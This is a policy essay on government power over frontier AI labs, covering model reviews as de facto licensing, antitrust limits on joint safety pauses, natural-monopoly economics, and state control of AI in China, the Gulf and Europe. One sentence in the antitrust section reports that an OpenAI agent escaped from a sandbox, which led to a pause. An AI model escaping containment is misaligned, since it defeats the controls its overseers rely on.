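In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally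 to a White House office.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry. It is at least as serious a danger that an administration fighting with a lab could press for a harsh finding about the lab's next model and use it to justify an export directive. Publishing the results would guard against both, because outside experts could compare how different labs were treated. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes enough for such a comparison.

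The move has some merit. A warning is of little use if it stays in a small office at the Commerce Department while other people decide what to do about the model. Staff who report to the White House can show test results to someone with the power to act on them, and they may get more funding. But the government could give testers access to decision-makers without giving those decision-makers control over the testers.

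### Does this amount to licensing?

Trump's order ruled out a license, and officials still call the reviews voluntary, but the June suspension suggests that they may not be entirely voluntary. One way to judge is to compare them with an undisputed licensing system, such as the approval of new drugs.

| | New drugs | Frontier models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the maker apply before release? | Yes, by law | No |
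| What must it show? | That the drug is safe and effective | Nothing that the government has published |
| Can officials stop the product? | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes in practice, through export controls |
| Can the maker appeal? | Yes, to the agency and then a court | Only through a difficult lawsuit |

The arrangement resembles licensing mainly in the third row, but that row matters a lot because a lab that expects to be stopped will ask for permission before releasing a model. Suppose a review delays a release by *e* days, while skipping it brings a suspension of *s* days with probability *q*. If the lab loses the same sales on each lost day, it does better to accept the review when *q* × *s* is greater than *e*.

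A lab that runs its own tests during a 30-day review might delay its release by only two days. If refusing the review risks an 18-day suspension, as in June, the lab should accept once the chance of suspension exceeds one in nine. If the review delays the release by ten days, the chance has to be above 56%. If it delays the release by the full 30 days, the lab should refuse even when suspension is certain. Labs would fear a suspension more than this calculation assumes, because it has no fixed length and drives customers away. But the calculation suggests that short reviews do as much to keep labs cooperating as the threat of suspension does. With the 90-day reviews in the earlier drafts, a voluntary system would have needed a much stronger threat.

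Cooperation is also poor evidence of coercion. A lab might share its models simply because it has little to lose by doing so, and because the NSA can tell it things about foreign hackers that it could not learn by itself. There would be better evidence of whether labs can refuse if one released a covered model over the government's objection, or abandoned a planned release because officials refused to allow it. Neither has come to light. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale in November although it rated the model's hacking ability as Critical, so the reviews are not blocking every dangerous model, at least when the model has safeguards.

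The export power has gaps that a licensing law would not have. It affects American customers only because labs can't easily separate them from foreigners. A lab that verified its users' nationality could obey a directive like the one in June and keep its domestic business, though it might still be unable to use its foreign researchers. Export rules also generally exempt software that anyone can download freely, so the government would find it much harder to stop the release of an American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo, and it could not recall the model afterward. If a court held that the 2018 law doesn't cover hosted models, most of the threat would disappear.

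For the companies selling the most capable closed models, the government therefore has something close to a veto. This power is weaker than licensing in one way, since nobody has to apply and a lab can release a model that officials have never seen. But it is stronger in another, because a license also binds the government. A drug regulator has to apply a known standard and give reasons when it refuses, and a company that wins approval can usually rely on it. Anthropic's agreement to let CAISI test its models did not protect the company on June 12.

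Biden's 2023 order allowed officials to demand information about a model but not to stop it. By late 2026, officials had shut down two models but had no clear power to make a lab tell them about a new one. Just Security doubts that this can improve without wider safety rules, because until those exist the Commerce Department may only be able to issue private orders to one company at a time.

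## Antitrust law and market concentration

Both market concentration and antitrust law could draw the government further into frontier AI. If one or two labs came to dominate the market, officials might regulate them like power companies or build a public alternative. If competing labs want to slow down together for safety, they may need the government's permission, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can be illegal.

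### When one lab is cheaper than four

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve at a lower total cost than several companies could. It usually arises when most of the cost is fixed. A city needs only one network of water pipes, and a second company would have to lay its own before selling any water. The cost of training a model is also fixed, since a lab pays it once however many people use the model.

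Suppose training a model costs $20 billion and customers want 10 billion units of use. A single firm serving all of them spends $2 a unit on training. If four equal firms each train their own model, each spreads $20 billion over 2.5 billion units, which comes to $8 a unit. Together they spend $80 billion on training, where one firm would spend $20 billion.

Customers might get none of the saving. A newcomer that expected to win a quarter of the market would need at least $8 a unit to break even, so the single firm could charge just under $8 and make almost $60 billion a year in profit. Both the price and the influence of a company that everyone depended on would then give the state reason to step in.

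The example leaves out the cost of running the model. With *n* equal firms, a training cost of *F* for each firm, total use of *Q* units and a running cost of *c* per unit, the average cost is *nF*/*Q* + *c*. If *c* is $10, the average cost is $18 a unit with four firms and $12 with one, so four firms cost 50% more than one instead of four times as much. Growth in demand also lowers the average cost. If customers wanted 40 billion units, training would cost $2 a unit even with four firms.

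### Breakup, regulation or a public option

Breaking up a natural monopoly is usually a mistake, because each new company has to pay the fixed cost again. In the example, splitting one lab into four raises the cost from $2 to $8. It makes more sense to separate different businesses, such as a lab and the cloud company that supplies its computing.

In a January 2025 report, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue or profits, some say in the labs' decisions, and some exclusivity. The labs had promised to spend much of the money they received on their partners' computing. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, make it expensive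 for a lab to change supplier, and give a cloud company private information about a lab it also competes with. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Regulators could forbid exclusive terms or stop cloud companies from seeing their partners' technical secrets. In June 2026, members of Congress reintroduced a broader proposal, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. It would limit how Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft favor their own products or tie products together, according to Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026), which opposes the bill. Officials would have to police contracts to enforce rules like these, but they would not have to run anything. The rules may also be less urgent than in early 2025, since Anthropic now leases Google-designed chips while Amazon remains a partner, and OpenAI rents capacity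 from several companies.

Utility regulation would go further. A regulator lets a utility recover its costs plus a fair return on its investment. If a $20 billion model lasts a year and the regulator allows a 10% return, the lab could collect $22 billion, or $2.20 a unit, plus running costs, which is far below $8. But a utility commission can take most of a year to set a price, and by then the model may be obsolete. A company that earns a return on everything it invests also has a reason to invest too much, which is a particular problem when nobody outside the lab knows what a training run should cost.

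Utilities also normally have to serve every customer on equal terms. For AI, this duty could conflict with safety. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations to keep it from some customers. A regulator would have to exempt dangerous models from the duty, and would then be deciding who may use them.

The last response is for the government to provide AI itself. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Alex Pascal and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that a government that buys all its AI from a few companies will face high prices and depend on firms whose interests differ from its own. They want publicly owned data centers and models, run by public employees, alongside utility-style rules for the private labs. A government with its own experts would also be better able to judge what contractors tell it.

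The cost of public AI depends on whether it has to be the best. An agency could download an American open-weight model, adapt it and offer it at the cost of running it, without paying to train its own. The model would be about six months behind the frontier, which is fine for answering tax questions or giving university researchers something to study. But Pascal and Sitaraman's argument is about national security, where a six-month lag may matter. A public lab that kept up with Anthropic might have to spend roughly as much on compute as Anthropic, whose bill was close to $40 billion a year in late 2026.

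### How concentrated the market is

Frontier AI does not look like a monopoly yet. In late November 2026, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave the two leading labs identical scores for their best models and put annualized revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. Google also competes at the frontier, and the best open-weight model was about three months behind.

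Falling prices suggest that labs face competition, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because even a monopolist usually cuts its price when its costs fall. Much of the 13-fold yearly decline that Epoch AI estimated came from better chips and methods. Customers' ability to switch is better evidence. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in about six months, and an ordinary business that reaches models through a standard software interface can often switch much faster. A lab that charged four times its costs would lose customers to rivals whose models are almost as good.

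Open-weight models also limit prices, because anyone can sell access to a downloaded model with little fixed cost to recover. This keeps older capabilities cheap whichever lab leads. But it also makes it harder for a lab to earn back its $20 billion, since something similar will be nearly free within a few months. If that pressure drove labs out of business, competition from open models could eventually make the market more concentrated, though it now prevents that.

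Whether the number of labs shrinks depends on whether the cost of entering the market grows faster than the market itself. So far the market has grown faster. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in the year to mid-2026, while Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year. Revenue cannot keep growing at that rate for long, and a newcomer would struggle to match the compute commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI, which Parekh puts at $895 billion and $750 billion. He already calls the frontier a two-horse race. Utility regulation is hard to justify while two strong rivals compete with Google close behind, but the case for it would improve quickly if one of them weakened.

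### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

A lab that fears its next model could be dangerous would like its competitors to pause too. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international way to slow development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic had also offered to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", according to Felstead's follow-up article in Lawfare.

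Accepting such an offer could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between separate businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most blatant kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without considering any justification. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to delay models reduces what customers can buy, so it resembles a cartel limiting output, even if the companies sincerely fear the technology they are building.

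Two cases show why good intentions may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers, saying they had delayed pollution controls by agreeing not to compete on them, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that rivals cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, which is very close to the argument for a joint AI pause.

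The labs have already faced such a claim. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

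An obvious weakness of the case is that Section 1 requires an agreement, and saying publicly that a rival has a good idea is not clearly a promise to do anything. A company may also slow down for its own reasons. OpenAI says that in September it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models because an agent had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. That was lawful by itself, but because it happened in the same month as the alleged agreement, plaintiffs could try to present it as OpenAI keeping its side of a bargain.

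Even a weak case can worry the labs, because successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses. Suppose 50 million people pay $240 a year for a chatbot and a slowdown makes the service worth 10% less. They would lose $24 each, or $1.2 billion together, and the labs would owe $3.6 billion.

It is less clear how much safety work this fear has prevented. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favors free markets, argues that the damage consists of projects that never happen. It cites a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models. Antitrust worries may explain that limit, but both labs also had ordinary commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from each other. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the labs have more legal room to coordinate on safety than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination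 Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman similarly wrote in September that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to begin.

Whether labs can cooperate legally depends largely on what they want to do. In their 2021 paper *AI & Antitrust*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield reviewed proposed forms of cooperation and concluded that careful design could reconcile many of them with competition law. For example, labs could have an independent body handle sensitive information and could talk to regulators early. Sharing a method for testing models is fairly safe because each lab remains free to compete. The paper also considered a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another project that was close to building human-level AI and help it instead. That promise would be much harder to defend because it removes a competitor, which antitrust law exists to prevent. The legal risk of an agreed pause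 falls between these two, and grows the longer the pause lasts and the less specific the danger is.

### Getting permission

The mildest form of permission is a letter from the Justice Department saying whether it would sue over a plan a company has described to it. The FTC gives similar advice. These answers describe only the agency's present intentions and do not stop customers from suing. The agencies could also publish general guidance. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, they withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. They began asking for views on new guidance in February 2026, according to ProMarket.

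Congress could protect the labs more fully. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests extending existing legal protections or copying a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill from the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, follows this model. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, provided they first told the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went.

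Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, defend the bill partly by pointing to the 2015 law. That precedent supports sharing information much better than it supports a joint slowdown. A company can warn a rival about hackers and still compete with it, but if it agrees not to release a model, it stops competing, at least for a while. Under the bill, the protection for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets, but the bill puts no such limit on agreements to delay.

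The bill requires the labs to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served a purpose other than safety. This could be hard to prove for a long pause, because pausing also saves money. Anthropic was spending almost $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, and a plaintiff would ask whether safety was the only reason to spend less.

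A third route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president, or an official acting for him, arrange "voluntary agreements" between competitors when conditions may threaten the national defense. The attorney general must first find, after consulting the FTC's chair, that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods, and the Energy Department used it in 2025 to organize the nuclear fuel industry. Both efforts were meant to increase production. Using the act to reduce production would be new, and opponents would probably challenge it.

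| Route | Protection from private lawsuits | What the government gains |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter | None | Advance knowledge of the plan |
| Schiff–Banks bill | A defense, if the labs prove their purpose | Notice, and a right to seek a court order |
| DPA voluntary agreement | A defense, if the labs follow the agreement | A part in writing, approving and overseeing the terms |

In each case the labs have to explain their plans to officials, and the stronger protections give officials more influence in return. Under the Senate bill, the attorney general could ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase AI risks overall. An administration that feared China might make that argument about almost any slowdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a version that Representative Bob Latta offered in June, would give officials still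 more power. Labs would have to notify both the attorney general and the FTC, and would lose their protection if either decided that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. A lab that relied on it would have to stay on good terms with those officials for as long as the agreement lasted. Under the DPA, officials would take part from the start and could refuse a pause unless, say, it exempted work for the military.

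Antitrust law also gives the labs a reason to ask for regulation, because it lets them lobby together for a law that slows all of them but bars them from privately agreeing to the same slowdown. A limit set by law isn't an agreement between rivals. Government oversight would also matter for the self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring in September, which they wanted to model on the organization that oversees American stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That organization works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews its rules. Without a comparable public overseer, an AI version would look more like an agreement among competitors.

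So far the government has mostly refused to give AI companies an antitrust exemption. Senators had secured a narrow one at one stage of negotiations over the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but AI companies were still asking for a broad one in the fall. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", a way to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call it a ruse.

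The two requests are consistent, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. A lab that wants everyone to slow down could achieve this through a rule or an agreement, and might ask for both because it expects to get neither. "Moat-digging" describes a licensing law better than a private pause, because the best open-weight developers could catch up with four labs that stopped for three months. The more realistic worry is that the labs would use a safety agreement to spend less on competing with one another.

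### The limits proposed in November and December

On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it the week before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or include a penalty.

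OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. These are also the standard reasons for antitrust law. OpenAI argues for shared rules because cautious labs would otherwise fall behind. The engineers unsuccessfully cited the same effect of competition as a defense in 1978.

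Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he criticized this one for ignoring reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A lab could therefore stay under the limit and still build a much more capable model.

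As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each lab would "individually" adopt limits and promise not to cross one until it could monitor its models well enough. "Individually" is the most important word for antitrust, because a company that makes such a promise alone has probably not agreed to anything with its rivals. But the limits are meant to be "common", and they protect a cautious lab only if it can count on the others to keep to them. The arrangement increasingly resembles an agreement as each lab becomes more confident that its rivals will do so.

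Publishing the figures also carries some antitrust risk. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Kaplan then published the equivalent figures for Anthropic. Courts are generally more suspicious when rivals exchange information in private or about future plans. Both labs published past results where customers and regulators could also read them, so this is probably safe. Checking compliance would be harder, because inspectors would need to know about unfinished training runs. If the labs inspected one another, they would have to share the secrets that antitrust lawyers most want them to keep from each other. A government inspector would avoid that problem, and would also give the state a continuing view of every lab's most advanced work.

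### When state involvement protects the largest labs

Government involvement can itself reduce competition. The government's model reviews follow an unpublished framework and use a classified threshold. Labs that take part learn from officials what the reviews are likely to catch, which foreign hackers to worry about and how to get through a review quickly. A new company has to find this out for itself. The venture capital firm a16z (2026), which invests in startups, argues that unclear rules hurt small companies most, because an investigation is expensive even if the company did nothing wrong. The firm has an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports it. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a startup with $100 million in sales.

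A capability threshold limits this effect by exempting startups with weak models. But the burden would still fall on the few new companies good enough to challenge the leaders, which matter most for competition. Publishing the procedures and keeping only the test questions secret would remove much of the advantage.

A government that relies on a few labs may also go easier on them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) reports that the Trump administration's AI plan recommended reviewing earlier FTC actions that unduly burdened AI innovation. It also cites an economist's warning that aggressive enforcement would weaken the United States against China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* raises the narrower concern that breaking up companies or making them share data could have unintended effects on security. For example, forcing a lab to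 share model weights with competitors would create more places to steal them from.

Military reliance on AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, delayed antitrust enforcement by decades but did not prevent it. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate the company from its equipment maker, which also did important military work. The Defense Department objected, and the case ended in 1956 with AT&T intact. When the Justice Department brought another case, the defense secretary again urged it to stop, but it continued, and AT&T broke up in 1984.

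In AI, military reliance may even help competition. The Defense Department could replace Claude because other labs had models nearly as good, so it has a reason to oppose a merger between leading labs. It has less reason to care whether a fifth or sixth lab survives, so it may want only enough competition to keep two or three approved suppliers.

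## State direction of AI in China and elsewhere

Chinese officials have most of the same reasons as American officials to want influence over AI labs: rivalry with the other superpower, military uses, dangerous capabilities and, in China's case, a shortage of advanced chips. The Chinese state owns the country's biggest banks, oil companies and telephone networks, but not its leading AI labs, which suggests that those reasons alone don't decide a government's role. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, and the Cairo Review describes Beijing's approach to them as "state steering" instead of nationalization.

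### How Beijing steers private labs

The most formal tool is registration. Since August 2023, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion in China has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. For the assessment, a 2024 technical standard requires the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. These rules cover services offered to the public, not models that a lab uses only internally. The regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, but the filing gives it no authority over training runs.

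The Communist Party's channels of influence over private companies are less visible. Many private Chinese firms have a party committee. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models. The stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats, and it probably gives officials more control than the US government gets from its 9.9% of Intel, which came without a board seat.

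The state also supplies much of what a lab needs to grow. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, provides for government purchases of computing services, leasing of compute, evaluation of models and national monitoring of computing capacity, according to the Cairo Review. The agency that supervises centrally owned companies is pressing them to build more compute and support open-source AI. Officials influence which chips labs buy, too. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for China. A lab that ignored official priorities could have more trouble getting compute and could lose state-owned customers.

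China's Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, describes private firms as an important part of the socialist market economy and promises them equal treatment. It also places the promotion of private business under the party's leadership, so the law is better evidence of what Beijing wants than of limits a company could enforce against the government.

The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic's engineers have worked inside the NSA. But a senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. Either way, the Chinese army needs a lab's cooperation less than the Pentagon does, because it can download an open-weight model and adapt it. When it does, the lab has no contract in which to set limits on use, so a dispute like the one over Claude's red lines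 could hardly arise.

### New controls in 2026

DeepSeek raised money from state-owned companies in November without giving up control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) after a round said to total about 100 billion yuan. The state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom took part. China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the money in an investment vehicle that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, so it indirectly owns only about 1.3% of the company, worth $1.2 billion.

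Even that overstates its influence. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地* (2026) ("DeepSeek's New 100-Billion-Yuan Round Closes") reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the partner that runs the vehicle and holds about 67% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. He keeps the votes while the new investors share in the profits.

The bigger changes were to export controls. On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The additions were still in draft when public comments closed on November 15, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. A company must now register before it transfers a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or lets a foreign buyer take control of it.

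The ministry's spokesperson said that the proposed ban covers AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and that AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities would need permission. These abilities are close to the ones in Mythos that alarmed Washington. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data that matters most to national security.

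The American directive of June 12 cut foreigners off from two models that ran on Anthropic's own servers. China's draft rules would not restrict that kind of access but would cover models deployed overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Releasing a model's weights openly would qualify for nearly automatic approval, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. An account linked to the state broadcaster named DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, as the first two companies to complete registration.

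Even if approval is "nearly automatic", the Chinese government, once its list is final, would learn of an open-weight release beforehand and could refuse it. The US government would struggle to block one. China has good reason to approve most releases, since open models win foreign users, but its government would still have authority over the release of models that can't be recalled afterward.

Chinese officials have also restricted travel by people who build AI models. *怕都跑去美國？* ("Afraid They'll All Run Off to America?"; 黃馨慧, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting that some leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to travel abroad since early 2026. By late September, the spouses and children of some executives needed it too, even for short trips. This is not a blanket ban, and the number of families covered is unclear. Separate rules, in force since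 September 15, let the state stop citizens from leaving the country if they have violated export or technology-transfer rules in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security.

Foreign investment is the third area. By July, new rules let officials review overseas investments on security grounds, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). The rules also covered sending technical experts abroad and training people there. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) ("They Fear a Leak of Technology"), citing Bloomberg, reports that Beijing also made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, and has moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology. Beijing forced the reversal even though Manus had already moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.

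### Why seizure would be costly, and what might prompt it

At the November valuation, Liang's holding is worth about $62 billion. If the state took DeepSeek, other Chinese founders and private investors would have to wonder whether it might take their companies too. The state might then have to replace private funding on the scale of the 150 billion yuan that DeepSeek has reportedly raised in two rounds since June. The Cairo Review adds that top engineers could leave and that a lab answering to officials would try new designs more slowly.

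The travel rules already do some of this harm. They keep today's leading engineers in China, but they give talented students a reason to go abroad before becoming important enough to need permission. InternetUA reports that Bloomberg drew the same conclusion. The loss of talent would take years to show up, which may be why officials accept it.

The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures under five conditions:

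1. A lab or model becomes strategically indispensable but resists state guidance, especially on military or security uses.
2. A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack or information flows that regulators can't control.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
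5. The state loses control of compute because labs rely on offshore clusters, foreign clouds or foreign capital.

Even then, the paper predicts tighter licensing, mandatory government access, controlled compute and limits on overseas use before any formal seizure. Some of these measures began within months of the analysis, although no Chinese lab had openly defied the state and no war had started. The fourth condition comes closest to explaining them, because Mythos arguably crossed such a threshold in April. Beijing may also tighten control whenever it can do so easily, in which case the five conditions predict a takeover better than they predict the steps before one.

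### Gulf money and electricity

The Gulf states have capital, energy and land, but no lab near the frontier and no legal authority over the American ones, so they buy shares. Abu Dhabi invests mainly through MGX, a company that the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in 2024. By early 2026 MGX had invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it was one of the original funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. Qatar's sovereign fund has bought into Anthropic and xAI. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, bought about 1.3% of xAI for $3 billion in a round that valued the company at roughly $230 billion. Humain's stake became SpaceX shares when SpaceX and xAI merged.

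Governments can also take part in AI development by supplying energy. Abu Dhabi is building a five-gigawatt data center campus that includes a one-gigawatt OpenAI site. Under the May 2025 agreement with Washington, the Emirates also promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. In return for supplying electricity, the state gets a large foreign customer and a share of the data centers.

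The United States can still limit all this by restricting chip exports. In November 2025, the Commerce Department cleared G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, each company's full allotment would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity.

None of these stakes seems to give its owner a say in what a lab trains, though they may still buy some goodwill. Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024, but in a July 2025 memo reported by Wired, Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment. He acknowledged that the prospect of money in later rounds could give such investors soft power. A lab that expects to need another $10 billion from a fund next year will probably listen to it, even if the fund owns only 1% of the lab and can't outvote other shareholders.

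### Public compute and public models

Singapore and European governments, including Britain's and Switzerland's, have built their own AI on a much smaller scale. The European Union's main plan is for up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund. Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, so the fund would pay for about 0.6 gigawatts across all five. OpenEuroLLM, a project to train open models in European languages, began in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million. Europe's strongest lab, Mistral, is private, though France's public investment bank owns shares in it.

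Britain opened its largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, in Bristol in July 2025. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. At full theoretical speed, it would take about seven months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that speed. The government plans to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 and has set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit, but it has no public model that competes with those of the leading labs. Its influence on those labs comes mostly from the AI Security Institute's tests.

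Switzerland has gone furthest toward a fully public model. In September 2025, its two federal technology institutes and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, with open weights and documented training data. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, one-sixteenth of Biden's threshold. The wider Swiss AI Initiative has about 20 million francs of core funding for 2025 to 2028, in addition to time on the national supercomputer.

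Singapore announced a S$70 million program in 2023 to develop models for Southeast Asian languages. Its researchers have built the largest ones by adapting open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba rather than training them from scratch. The combined budgets of this program and OpenEuroLLM are roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Singapore also has a financial stake in frontier development through GIC, which invests the country's reserves and helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026.

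A model that lags the frontier may be good enough. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) scores AI systems on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with national rules, and argues that smaller local models can beat frontier ones in most institutions. For a regulated European bank, it suggests giving trust a weight of 35% and national compliance 30%. With those weights, a model that scored zero on capability and affordability could still get 65 points out of 100, so much of the conclusion comes from the choice of weights. The argument is reasonable for tax offices and schools, but it is of little help to a government that needs to find flaws in its networks before an attacker with GPT-6.2 Astra does.

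### The same pressures, different roles

| Place | Main driver | Main instruments | Control over frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Security risk, rivalry with China | Reviews, contracts, export orders | Close to a veto over releases of closed models |
| China | Rivalry, leaks of technology, political stability | Registration, party channels, export and travel permits | High over release and transfer, lower over research |
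| Gulf states | Income after oil | Sovereign funds, land, power | Little beyond goodwill |
| European Union | Dependence on foreign suppliers | AI Act, public compute | Legal power over models sold there |
| United Kingdom | Safety risk | Testing, public compute | Access by agreement |
| Switzerland | Independence, research | Public model | None, but full control of its own model |
| Singapore | Local languages, investment returns | Adapted models, sovereign fund | Little |

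In this table, more government ownership does not go with more government control. The Gulf funds own parts of several American labs but have almost no control over them. The European Union owns no part of these labs, yet its AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the European market. Beijing can stop a release, a sale or a founder's travel, even though a state-owned company holds only 1.3% of DeepSeek.

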